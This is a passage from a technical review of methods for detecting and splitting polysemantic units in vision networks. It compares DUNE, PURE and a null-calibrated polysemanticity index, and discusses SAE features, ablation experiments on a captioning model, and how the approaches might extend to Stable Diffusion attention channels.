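*DUNE*, from a team that includes Hesse, needs no class labels. It also clusters contributions from the preceding layer, but its clustering algorithm chooses the number of groups. It then splits the unit's incoming weights among new subunits, one per group. Suppose a unit has weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 from three upstream units. Dogs excite it through the first, violins through the second, and both equally through the third. The dog subunit gets the weights (0.6, 0, 0.1) and the violin subunit gets (0, 0.4, 0.1). If a dog image sets the upstream units to 1, 0 and 1, the subunits give 0.7 and 0.1, which add up to the original unit's 0.8. The sums match for every image because the subunits' weights add up to the original weights.

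Three vision-language models compared the top nine images of units from different methods, all applied to a vision transformer trained to classify images. They judged the *DUNE* subunits more coherent in 79% of the comparisons that included them, and the original units more coherent in 40% of the comparisons that included those. Most of the paper's other experiments used DINOv2, which learns without class labels. In one of these, *DUNE* divided 673 of the layer's 768 units. This is a far larger share than the few hundred out of 2,048 in *PURE*, but the two papers used different networks and criteria, so neither figure is a general estimate of how common polysemanticity is.

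Splitting units one at a time can produce duplicate subunits in layers where concepts are spread across channels. If fur is spread over 50 channels, each of them may get its own fur subunit. *DUNE* acknowledges that subunits of different units can represent the same concept. An SAE could represent fur with a single feature, but it would reconstruct the layer with some error.

### Comparing a score with chance

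A clustering program will divide any set of images into groups, so we need to know what score to expect by chance. Gupta and Kumar address this in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. Their index is for finding mixed units and doesn't split them. It takes the 50 image patches that most activate a channel, embeds them with CLIP, and tries dividing them into two to five clusters. Three measurements follow:

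- $S$: how compact and well separated the clusters are.
- $Q$: how closely the clusters match the images' class labels.
- $D$: how clearly one text description fits each cluster better than the next best one.

The program compares each measurement with 20 randomised versions and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means no better than chance. The index is the product of the three resulting numbers. A channel at chance on every measurement has an index of 0.125, and one that is two standard deviations above chance on every measurement has an index of 0.68.

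In a ResNet-50 classifier, scores were higher in the last of its four layer groups than in the third, and most high-scoring channels divided best into two or three clusters. Gupta and Kumar conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth. But $Q$ and $D$ both tend to be higher for clusters with familiar names, and the strongest channels in the earlier layers responded to things like fur, stripes and latticework. Some of the trend may arise because concepts in later layers are easier to name, rather than because each channel has more of them.

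The calibration has a more basic problem. For $S$, the paper describes rotating all the embeddings together at random. This leaves every distance between images unchanged, so the clusters stay the same and $S$ should come out at about chance for every channel. Yet the paper reports that $S$ separated real channels from randomised ones perfectly, so the actual calculation may have differed from the description. The paper also reports two different AUROCs for the full index, 0.599 in the text and 0.987 in a table (0.5 would be guessing and 1 perfect). $D$ never compares the clusters with one another, so two clusters that both clearly show dogs would raise the index.

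Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring channels by pasting new patches over the part of an image that excited the channel most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, and a patch from the channel's other cluster lowered it. They take this as evidence that the clusters are real. However, a polysemantic channel should respond strongly to patches from either cluster, since both came from its top 50. The activation may have dropped because patches from the other cluster clashed with their surroundings.

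The main differences between the methods are these:

| Method | What it clusters | What it compares the result with | What happens to a mixed unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PURE* | Contributions from the preceding layer | Clusters of activations or of DINOv2 embeddings | New images go to the nearest cluster; the network stays the same |
| Gupta and Kumar | CLIP embeddings of image patches | Randomised data | It gets a high score but stays whole |
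| *DUNE* | Contributions from the preceding layer | The original units, SAEs and other decompositions | Subunits that add up to the original replace it |

### How far the scores depend on the method

An embedding can group images differently from the neuron being scored. One neuron in *PURE* seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills, which would make a neuron with one visual meaning look polysemantic. This error could be common in image generators, where many features are purely visual.

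The opposite error is also possible. Dreyer and colleagues mention zebra stripes and fish stripes, which are close in meaning but may be quite different features in a network that has to distinguish the two animals.

Changing the text encoder or the number of images can reorder the units. When Gupta and Kumar recalculated $D$ with a different text encoder, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.21. When they used 40 patches per channel instead of 50, the new channel ranking had a correlation of about 0.42 with the original. Correlations this low mean that many channels change rank, although Gupta and Kumar describe the rankings as robust.

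The number of clusters also matters. In *PURE*, some ResNet-50 neurons appeared to have three meanings, which two clusters did not separate well. An algorithm that sets the number automatically avoids this problem, but its settings still determine the smallest group that counts as a concept.

Different scores can also rank the same methods differently. In *DUNE*, a JumpReLU SAE had a better (lower) polysemanticity score than DINOv2's original units, at 20.0 against 23.5 (scores are multiplied by 100). But its clarity was worse, at 53.5 against 59.9, and the vision-language judges preferred it in 27% of comparisons, against 43% for the original units. This is the pattern in the last row of the earlier table, where the top images have too little in common to form distinct groups.

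Most of these scores use only the top images, and the results depend on which images are in the collection. To test weaker responses as well, *DUNE* chose the concept that best described each unit and used it to predict the unit's activation on a separate set of images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was about 0.10 for DINOv2's original units and 0.34 for the subunits. Even after splitting, one concept explained only a small part of a typical unit's behavior. People had similar trouble in the prediction experiments that used less extreme photographs.

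### A readable feature may still be unused

A high score for an SAE feature shows that its top images have something in common, but it doesn't show that later layers use the feature. Shabalin and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs can produce interpretable features even from language models with random weights. Such a model hasn't learned any concepts, so the patterns must come from its inputs and architecture.

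*DUNE* compared how well different units control a model that writes image captions. The researchers asked the model whether an object, such as a cake, was in the picture and used gradients to find the units that supported the answer "yes". They then set those units to zero and had the model describe the picture. Zeroing the original units removed the object from 19% of captions, compared with 10–12% for four kinds of SAE and 69% for the subunits. Zeroing the subunits also removed more of the other objects. Captions kept 56% of them, compared with 78% for the original units.

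Zeroing SAE features controlled the output less well than zeroing the original units, although the same kinds of SAE had scored better on most measures of monosemanticity in DINOv2. Setting the features to negative values worked much better. With negative values, the best SAE setting removed the object from 53% of captions while keeping 60% of the other objects, a better balance than any setting achieved with the original units. So SAE features can be useful controls, but we can't tell from their monosemanticity scores how strongly they will affect the output or what kind of intervention will work.

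### Scoring attention channels

These methods could in principle be applied to the attention blocks of Stable Diffusion. Each block's output projection is a 1 × 1 convolution, a kind of layer that *DUNE* can split, so researchers could divide each channel of the block's update into subunits without changing the generated images. This would not split the part of the signal that bypasses the block, and *DUNE* doesn't yet extend to attention heads.

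Cropping would need more care than in a convolutional network. For vision transformers, Dreyer and colleagues used enlarged activation maps to decide which part of an image to keep, and that method could work here. Each channel would also need a separate score at each timestep.

Random directions in the same layer would be a good baseline, as with dataset examples. If raw channels scored better than random directions but worse than SAE features, that would fit the earlier expectation that a block's output channels are only partly aligned with concepts. Scoring all 1,280 channels of up.1.1 with 30 images each would take 38,400 embeddings per time-step.
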